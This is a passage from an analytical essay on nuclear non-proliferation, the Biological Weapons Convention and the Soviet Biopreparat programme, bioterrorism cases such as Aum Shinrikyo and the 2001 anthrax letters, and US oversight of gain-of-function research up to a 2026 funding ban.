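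Part of Miller's evidence is timing. *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of him, reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. In 1976 the United States made its military and economic support conditional on nuclear restraint. But other things changed in those years too. India's 1974 test frightened the countries that exported nuclear technology into tightening their rules, and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had risen from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. Miller's better evidence is that the countries most dependent on the United States were the most likely to hold back. The treaty alone wouldn't produce that pattern, since it bound all its members alike. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, gave up programmes they had already begun, even though both faced serious threats.

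*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) argues that the treaty was less a bargain between countries with and without nuclear weapons than an arrangement by which Washington and Moscow jointly preserved their advantage. Either superpower might have let a friend arm if it expected the other to do the same. Together they could discipline their own allies and put pressure on everybody else. In 1977, although the two were rivals almost everywhere else in Africa, Soviet officials told the Americans that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from several governments helped prevent it.

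The main rival explanation is that most countries never wanted the bomb. Robichaud thinks the vast majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it. That must be true of most of the treaty's 191 members, which had neither the industry to build one nor an enemy that would justify the expense. The explanation is less convincing for the countries on McNamara's list. Of the four that didn't build a bomb, Australia, Japan and West Germany had American defence treaties, and Sweden was neutral. None of the four that did build one had such a treaty. This small sample fits the idea that countries gave up the bomb because an ally's bomb protected them, though Britain and France built their own despite being American allies.

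These explanations overlap considerably, since a government deciding whether to build nuclear weapons weighs the sanctions it would suffer and the protection it would lose. If Miller or Coe and Vaynman are right, the restriction succeeded partly because many governments couldn't risk defying a superpower. Concentrated power was then both a cause and a result of the low number of nuclear states.

### Would more nuclear states be worse?

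The political scientist Kenneth Waltz doubted that it was worth keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries low. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that leaders start wars because they hope to win with bearable losses. An attacker facing a nuclear-armed country could lose several cities even if its army won every battle. The defender doesn't need to match the attacker's arsenal, as long as a few of its warheads would probably survive an attack. Waltz thought this risk would make almost any ruler cautious, including a reckless one, and he expected the slow spread of nuclear weapons to make the world more peaceful.

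Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a book they published together in 1995, replied that the large organisations controlling the weapons don't behave like one careful person. Military officers tend to favour attacking before an enemy grows stronger. They may also neglect to hide or protect their weapons, so that the other side could hope to destroy them all in one strike. Organisations also carry on with routines that they should stop. Sagan discovered that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a California base where other missiles carried nuclear warheads.

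India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, provide some evidence for both Waltz and Sagan. A year later, Pakistani soldiers crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil in Kashmir, and the two countries fought a war that killed over a thousand people. Waltz could cite the war's limited scale, while Sagan could cite the fact that two nuclear-armed countries fought at all. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

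As more countries get nuclear weapons, the number of pairs of possible enemies grows faster than the number of countries. Nine countries make 36 pairs, and 25 make 300. Suppose that about one pair in ten is hostile, and that each hostile pair has a 0.1% chance of nuclear war in any year. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 18% with four hostile pairs and about 78% with thirty. These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out the main benefit Waltz claims, which is that nuclear weapons would prevent conventional wars. If those wars would have killed millions, his case is stronger than the percentages suggest. But it still depends on nuclear deterrence failing extremely rarely, because one failure between two large countries could kill more people than decades of conventional war.

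Sagan's argument seems stronger, mainly because the record Waltz relied on is short and contains several narrow escapes. Waltz was more convincing about who is harmed by keeping the number of nuclear states low. In 2012 he argued that Iran should get the bomb, because Israel's regional monopoly left its neighbours unable to deter it.

### The charge of discrimination

An Argentine critic called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, made a harsher comparison in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published a few months after India's 1998 nuclear tests. He asked why deterrence, if it keeps the peace in the West, wouldn't also do so in India.

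Defenders of the treaty can answer that an unfair rule may still leave everyone safer, including people in the countries it disadvantages. Argentines would probably not have been better off if both Argentina and Brazil had nuclear weapons. That doesn't settle Singh's question, which was about India, a country that borders nuclear-armed China. The exporting countries partly conceded his point in 2008, when they allowed India to buy civilian nuclear technology even though it had never joined the treaty. Members that had given up weapons in exchange for the same technology could reasonably feel cheated.

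The privileged countries have some flexibility that the others lack. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries, whose pilots would drop some of them in a war. The allies' governments say this complies with Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the United States controls the bombs until a war. In 2025 Britain announced it would join the arrangement by buying 12 American aircraft that can carry the bombs.

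### Promises of disarmament

The nuclear-weapon states have cut their arsenals a great deal but have never come close to giving them up. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 warheads between them. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed countries had 12,187 in January 2026, almost 86% of them American or Russian. The combined American and Russian total has therefore fallen by more than 80%.

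The fall in the world's total number of nuclear warheads is nearly over, and continues only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number in military stockpiles, which armed forces could use, rose by about 130 during 2025 to 9,745. China had around 620, about 20 more than a year earlier, and its total is growing faster than any other country's. In March 2026 France announced an increase in its arsenal and stopped publishing its size.

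Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it indefinitely in 1995, partly on the strength of disarmament promises. They agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and on a 64-point plan in 2010 (Gaillot 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*). But in February 2026 the United States and Russia let New START expire, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, which had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Its expiry left the two countries without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years and ended the exchange of official figures that outsiders had used to check their estimates. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year while the two governments talked.

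### Khan and North Korea

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that supplied a European enrichment company. He took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s his network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

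Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so it had made no promises under it. The episode also shows that having few nuclear states doesn't guarantee that they are careful, since Khan, a single insider in one country, did more to spread enrichment than most governments have. The export controls that followed India's test still helped, because they forced Khan to use front companies and many small suppliers, which slowed his customers and gave intelligence agencies more chances to notice. Libya never built a working enrichment plant, and it gave up the programme in December 2003.

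North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. Inspectors caught it hiding plutonium in the early 1990s, and it withdrew in January 2003. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

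CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has made a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is accurate but a bit generous, because North Korea collected plutonium while it was a member. The record still suggests that leaving is conspicuous enough to deter most governments.

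### The wars over Iraq and Iran

Enforcing non-proliferation has led to far more deaths since 1945 than proliferation has. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, claiming that it was hiding nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Less than two weeks earlier, the head of the IAEA had told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the years after the invasion.

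The Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't require the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the Security Council never authorised it. Inspectors had correctly reported that they found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but two nuclear-armed governments, the United States and Britain, invaded anyway. It's hard to know how much the fear of proliferation mattered to those governments compared with their other reasons for removing Saddam Hussein, but it was the main thing that persuaded the public. A rule that forbids nuclear weapons to some countries gives the others a standing justification for attacking them, which they can use even when they are mistaken or insincere.

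Iran is a less clear case. It ran a secret weapons programme until the early 2000s and has since enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade while insisting that it wants only civilian power. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. American and Israeli airstrikes on 28 February 2026 began a war that President Trump said was meant to stop Iran from getting a bomb. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported in May that Iran still hadn't let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025.

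The strikes may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but they also made it harder to tell whether Iran is building one. Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bombed plants that Iran, a member, had opened to inspectors. Other governments can also see that foreign forces have attacked Iraq, Libya and Iran, which all stopped short of a bomb, but have not attacked North Korea since it tested one. The bomb may not be the only reason, because North Korea's artillery can reach Seoul and already made the country hard to attack, but that is unlikely to reassure a government that fears an attack.

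### The conference of May 2026

Members review the treaty roughly every five years, and the latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed. There had never been three failures in a row before, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*.

The immediate cause of the deadlock at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a sentence in the draft stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, according to diplomats who were there (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its plants. Russia's objections had apparently already led to the removal of paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on the Ukrainian nuclear power station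 that Russian troops occupy.

The treaty remains in force without a final document, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) still calls its record on proliferation impressive by historical standards. No new country has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea. But Russia, which was helping to draft the treaty's rules in 1968, now protects North Korea, which later broke them. If Coe and Vaynman are right that cooperation between the great powers held the order together, that protection is a worse sign than the lack of a final document.

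At the conference in New York, the five nuclear-weapon states accused one another of secret tests and dangerous build-ups, but they worked together to strip the draft of specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals. The final version called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help with disarmament later. The next conference is due in 2031.

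## Are states safer holders of biological weapons than private groups?

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons for every member, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets some members have nuclear weapons. A member that wants germ weapons therefore has to cheat. The Soviet Union did so on an enormous scale, even though it was responsible for keeping the treaty's official papers, along with the United States and Britain. Private groups have also wanted these weapons, and comparing their record with that of states is the most direct way to check the assumption that governments are safer holders.

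### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had already given up its own weapons and proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet government opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the Americans. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony to the US Congress, that the two governments removed a ban on research and a right to on-site inspection from the British draft.

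Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to hold germs or toxins unless a peaceful use, such as medical research, justifies both the type and the amount. The same flask of anthrax can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing, but this method works poorly for germs because they multiply. The convention also has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

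### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme began in 1928 but had stagnated by the late 1960s, when some senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) credits the programme's revival mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov was an ambitious biochemist with good contacts in the West. Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed on the field, and promising new weapons was a way to get money for genetics. General Yefim Smirnov ran the weapons programme and wanted to keep it. Zilinskas thinks he probably told doubters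 that the Americans had only pretended to end theirs.

A top-secret Soviet decree of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which looked civilian and did much of the new research. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it ran 40 to 50 facilities, and the military tested weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who interviewed many former employees for their 2012 history of the programme, put the programme's staff at 65,000. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* repeats that figure in its review of the book. At least seven or eight plants could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to start.

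Soviet aircraft could spray germs or drop them in small bombs, but according to Leitenberg they could not reach the United States this way, apart from Alaska. The likely targets were Western Europe and China.

Officials kept the programme more secret than nuclear weapons because the nuclear programme was legal. Biopreparat's own managers didn't know the war plans, and Brezhnev's Politburo (the party's top committee) left most military questions to the generals. So a few officers, scientists and party officials decided to break a treaty on behalf of some 250 million people.

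American intelligence may have made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army used false reports to mislead Soviet weapons scientists. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States still had a secret biological programme. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that his interviews had convinced him it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. The relevant Soviet files are still closed. Inspections would have let the United States prove that it had disarmed, and without them sceptical colleagues would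 have found Smirnov's claim hard to refute.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Posters warned against uninspected meat, officials burned it at road checkpoints, and police shot stray dogs. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

The infected-meat story held up quite well. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States and described 96 cases, attributing 79 of them to eating infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking for years to send independent scientists, found their case plausible but wanted more evidence. He got a team into the city in 1992.

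Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) did not have the hospital records for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, so they used gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with relatives and a list of 68 dead people whose families the Russian government had compensated. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and worked out where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April.

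Sixty of the 66 patients whose locations were known had lived or worked in a strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometres away.

Meselson and colleagues dated the release to Monday 2 April. Five men who fell ill lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes at a base inside it, and those classes began that day. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but in fewer than 2% of readings for the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. Infected meat would have spread through shops and family meals, so there would be no reason for the cases to line up with the wind. The team calculated that the facility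 had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told the American television programme Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter, and that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. His estimate of the deaths is probably too high. At a ceramics factory inside the strip, 1% to 2% of the workers fell ill. If all 1.2 million residents had breathed the same dose, that rate would give at most 24,000 cases, which would still have made it one of the worst industrial accidents in history.

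Meselson and colleagues proved where the spores came from but not what the facility was doing with them. Zilinskas says that the facility mass-produced germs for weapons, and that the military moved production to Kazakhstan after the accident. The false story had protected the programme for thirteen years by May 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, then Russian president, said that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979.

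### Defectors and denials

Western governments had suspected the Soviet Union of cheating since at least 1980. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. He revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the biological weapons programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg cites Politburo documents proving that Gorbachev knew about it, though he denied it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher. Soviet military officials also habitually lied to Gorbachev. He was negotiating away thousands of nuclear missiles at the time, yet he couldn't or wouldn't close this programme.

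Yeltsin admitted in 1992, under American pressure, that the programme had existed and had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their jobs. In September 1992 Russia agreed to give American and British visitors access to its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western money helped to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and visitors there were satisfied, but the three main military laboratories stayed closed to visitors.

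### Aum Shinrikyo

Few terrorist groups have had resources comparable to those of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a world-ending war and decided to hasten it. The sect recruited science graduates and had perhaps 10,000 members in Japan. It claimed many more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth run as high as $1 billion.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed. In 1990 members drove around Tokyo spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in eastern Tokyo, and neighbours complained about the smell. Scientists who later tested a sample found a strain used to vaccinate animals, which is harmless to people.

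The sect had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. Published estimates put its chemical weapons effort at around $30 million and 80 people. A sarin attack on the town of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people. On 20 March 1995, five members released impure sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 people, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2020. More than 5,000 people went to hospital.

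Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study of the sect. Danzig and his colleagues compared living with such groups to Russian roulette, since most attempts come to nothing but nobody knows in advance which ones will. Other private efforts fit that description. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon to keep voters at home, making 751 people ill but killing none.

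### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI's first well-known suspect was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He was innocent, and the government settled his lawsuit for $5.8 million. Investigators then compared mutations in the posted spores with samples from laboratories that held the same strain, and traced them to a flask in the care of Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at Fort Detrick. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and concluded that he had acted alone.

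In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the science behind this conclusion. It agreed that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from the flask, but found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle their origin. The FBI replied that it had other evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory, but the case never went to trial.

Even if Ivins was not the attacker, the attacker very probably worked in, or had help from, an institution that a government trusted, because only a limited number of laboratories held the strain used. A government that keeps dangerous germs also employs people who know how to use them, and it can't be sure that all of them are trustworthy. Pakistan's nuclear programme had the same weakness, since A. Q. Khan was one of its own engineers. After the attacks, the United States raised its spending on biological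 defence from under $1 billion a year to several billion, which paid for more laboratories and trained more people to work with dangerous germs.

### Means and motives

The case for trusting states rests mainly on their restraint. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war after 1945. Iraq loaded missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War but didn't fire them, perhaps because it feared nuclear retaliation. Leitenberg found that "virtually no proliferation" followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, though thousands of weapons scientists lost their pay. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a report from the treaty talks, credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a large part in keeping these weapons from spreading as widely as many had feared.

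Aum, by contrast, attacked as soon as it thought it could and kept trying after each failure. If Asahara had commanded Biopreparat's staff and factories, a great many people would probably have died.

But states have killed more people with biological weapons than private groups have. During the Second World War, the Japanese army's Unit 731 experimented on prisoners and spread plague among Chinese civilians. Estimates of the deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The accident at Sverdlovsk alone killed more than twice as many people as Aum's two sarin attacks and the anthrax letters combined.

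Soviet restraint is also weaker evidence than it looks. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas, partly from guesswork, that the military expected to use germs in a world war, possibly by spreading smallpox or plague among survivors of a nuclear exchange. That war never came, for reasons that had little to do with biological weapons. A deliberate smallpox epidemic could have spread far beyond the countries at war, so the Soviet Union was prepared to risk much greater harm than Aum ever came close to causing.

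On the record so far, states have been the more dangerous holders of biological weapons, because they had ample skill, while private groups that wanted to use such weapons lacked it and killed few people. The main practical defect of the Biological Weapons Convention was that it provided no way to detect state weapons programs.

### What governments say now

The Biological Weapons Convention had 189 members in December 2025, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). In April 2025 the US State Department (2025) accused two of them, Russia and North Korea, of running offensive biological weapons programmes.

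| Country | American assessment, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme that "absorbed" the Soviet one; is renovating a former military virus centre |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research; its peaceful and forbidden work are hard to tell apart |
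| China | Had a programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s and hasn't shown that it destroyed it; does military research on toxins |

These are one government's judgements, and the evidence behind them is mostly secret. In 2003 the same government said that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories, which did not exist. Its finding on Russia has also changed more than once. In 2005 it said that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive programme, as Arms Control Today (2005) reported. In 2019 it said only that it couldn't conclude that Russia had met its obligation to destroy the old one, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Better intelligence, worse relations or both may explain the firmer language of 2025.

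Russia has also made accusations, claiming in 2022 that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. Ukraine denied this. The UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about any violation, and the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation that November, according to *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Russia was still repeating the charge in 2026.

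Secrecy creates suspicion even around ordinary accidents. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026) describes how officials gave conflicting accounts after an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in the autumn of 2026. Plague occurs naturally in Russia and needs to be studied, so such a death is not evidence of weapons work, but outsiders had no quick way to check whether any was involved.

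Members tried in the 1990s to add binding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American laboratories and drug companies. A new working group has been meeting since 2023. On the second day of its August 2026 session, the chairman said members had agreed on 90.6% of its final report. The text still to be agreed includes some of the hardest questions. American diplomats questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and Russia and Iran had objected to other parts of the text in earlier sessions. The group's last meeting is due in December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

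The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes a permanent body that would combine remote monitoring with limited visits and grade members' compliance on a scale instead of declaring them guilty or innocent. That seems realistic about what inspectors can prove. Such a body would probably not have exposed each of Biopreparat's laboratories, but a programme with 65,000 staff would have had much more trouble hiding from regular visitors.

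### If skill becomes cheap

Aum's biological failures came from a lack of skill. A competent microbiologist would probably have noticed that the sect was growing a vaccine strain. If better equipment or advice from AI systems made such expertise easy to get, the comparison between states and private groups could change quickly.

Two figures mentioned earlier give a sense of how quickly the private threat could grow as skills spread. By one estimate, 30,000 people can create new pathogens, and Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy civilisation if they could. At a rate of one in a million, and if skill and intent were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.03, which means about a 3% chance that even one exists. If a hundred times as many people had the skill, the expected number would be three, and the chance of at least one would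 be about 95%. Private attackers could then become the larger danger even if the number of states willing to run a secret programme hardly changed.

Skill and intent are probably related, but the relationship could run either way. People who spend ten years training as virologists mostly want to cure diseases, and colleagues may notice if one of them doesn't. But Aum sought out scientists, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters had worked at Fort Detrick for decades. A government can vet 30,000 specialists, although vetting didn't stop the anthrax letters. It can't vet three million people the same way, so it would have to rely much more on controlling materials, such as made-to-order DNA, and on vaccines and early detection.

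## Who should control research that makes viruses more dangerous?

Many of the people best able to make a dangerous virus are publicly funded university researchers who hope to publish their findings. Some of them do *gain-of-function research*, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread between mammals. They want to learn which natural viruses are close to causing a pandemic. Critics fear that a laboratory accident, or someone following published methods, could start one.

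People who complain about secrecy in this field may mean that journals withhold methods, that officials hide who reviews the experiments, or that laboratories hide accidents. Someone can reasonably support one of these kinds of secrecy and oppose the others.

### Two studies of bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely spreads between people. By the end of 2011 it had killed more than half of the roughly 570 people with confirmed infections, though doctors had probably missed many mild cases. That year Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund both studies. Fouchier submitted his to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

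The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to read the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. In January flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such experiments, but it lasted a year. In February a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, attended mostly by flu scientists, favoured publishing everything after a delay.

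The board reversed itself on 30 March 2012, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised manuscripts had clarified some points, including that Fouchier's virus hadn't killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Officials had also briefed the members privately. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter, which soon leaked, that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

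Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which told him that European Union export rules on dual-use goods and know-how required him to get a licence before sending his manuscript to an American journal. He objected to this as censorship but applied, and got the licence in late April. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015. The Dutch government could therefore have stopped him from publishing, while the US government, which had helped to fund the study, could only give advice.

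### Who would approve the approved scientists?

The NSABB proposed sharing the methods privately with scientists and health officials who had a legitimate need for them. The editor of *Science* said he was willing to cut details from the paper only if such a system existed, but nobody could say who would run it.

The US government was the obvious candidate to decide who could see the results, but under a 1985 policy it either classified research or left it open, and it had no established way to share unclassified results with selected foreigners. Journals couldn't vet recipients. The WHO had neither the staff nor much desire to decide which scientists from its member states to trust.

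The countries that most needed the details were also awkward for Washington to judge. H5N1 was circulating in Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, whose laboratories would have been among the first to see a dangerous change in a natural virus. Indonesia had already stopped sharing virus samples in 2007, because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Indonesian officials would have seen a list of approved scientists drawn up in Washington as another case of foreigners controlling who benefited from work on the virus.

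Someone on the list would probably also have leaked the methods. If 300 scientists received them, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them each year, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 78%. These numbers are invented, but methods shared with enough scientists to be useful would be hard to keep secret.

The case for withholding methods is that they could help a state weapons programme or a skilled terrorist, and nobody can take them back once they are published. The case against is that without them, other scientists can't check a result, and officials who test birds don't know which warning signs to look for. In 2011, withholding also came late. Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference in Malta, so other laboratories knew that it was possible, and several groups of reviewers and colleagues had read the papers. A single journal or author could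 also have undone everyone else's restraint by publishing, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A funder that refuses to pay for an experiment avoids all of these problems, provided that nobody else pays.

### A funding pause and a hidden panel

In October 2014, after a run of accidents in government laboratories that year, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them.

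NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Under a new framework, a panel inside the Department of Health and Human Services would review any proposal that a funding agency thought might create a more dangerous pandemic germ. The department published the criteria but not the reviewers' names or their reasons. In February 2019 *Science* reported that the panel had quietly approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

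The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, objected that month in a Washington Post article, *The U.S. is funding dangerous experiments it doesn't want you to know about* (2019). They argued that because a pandemic would harm people everywhere, the public should be able to read the arguments for taking the risk and find out who had accepted it.

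Officials had some reasons for confidentiality. Reviewers may criticise a colleague more frankly in private, and an applicant's rivals could steal ideas from a published review. Virologists have also received death threats since the COVID-19 pandemic began. But NIH normally publishes the membership of its grant panels without saying who reviewed which application, and it could have done the same here. It's also hard to check an unnamed reviewer for conflicts of interest in a field this small. Of the three kinds of secrecy, secrecy about who the reviewers are seems the easiest to give up, since their names wouldn't help a terrorist make a virus.

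Even if the reviewers had been named, the panel would have seen only the handful of projects that funding agencies sent it. For example, NIH funded bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, through an American charity called EcoHealth Alliance, and NIH staff decided that this research didn't need the panel's review. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than expected.

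### The 2026 ban

In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the framework with older rules on dual-use research. The new policy covered more germs and gave scientists and their institutions the first responsibility for identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to replace it and, in the meantime, suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research".

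The replacement policy took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for experiments that are likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, helping it to spread or infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct one. A single review body will check that borderline proposals fall outside the ban. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

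The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such work, welcomed the ban and writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that it covers experiments like the two H5N1 studies. The American Society for Microbiology called the banned categories too broad and said that ending that research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson asks defenders for one example of dangerous gain-of-function work, as opposed to milder genetic studies, that helped to produce a test, drug or vaccine. That is a reasonable challenge, but it is hard to settle when the two sides disagree about which studies count as dangerous.

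SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that some people who want tighter rules also dislike the vague wording. Virologists routinely check whether a virus can escape an antibody or a drug, and the ban's list of outcomes includes resistance to treatment. Whether the ban covers such a study is a matter of judgement, because it depends on how likely resistance is and whether it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The people who make that judgement will therefore have considerable power over virology.

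The public may learn more about the review body's members than it did about the 2017 panel. The body must "provide the names" of its members, but the policy doesn't specify who will receive them. It must also publish its recommendations every year, leaving out anything that might compromise national security, laboratory security or business secrets. Officials can ask for a faster review of work that is critical to national security, which is also the work they are most likely to leave out of the public report. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director pledges "strong and transparent oversight", and publishing the names would be an easy way to begin.

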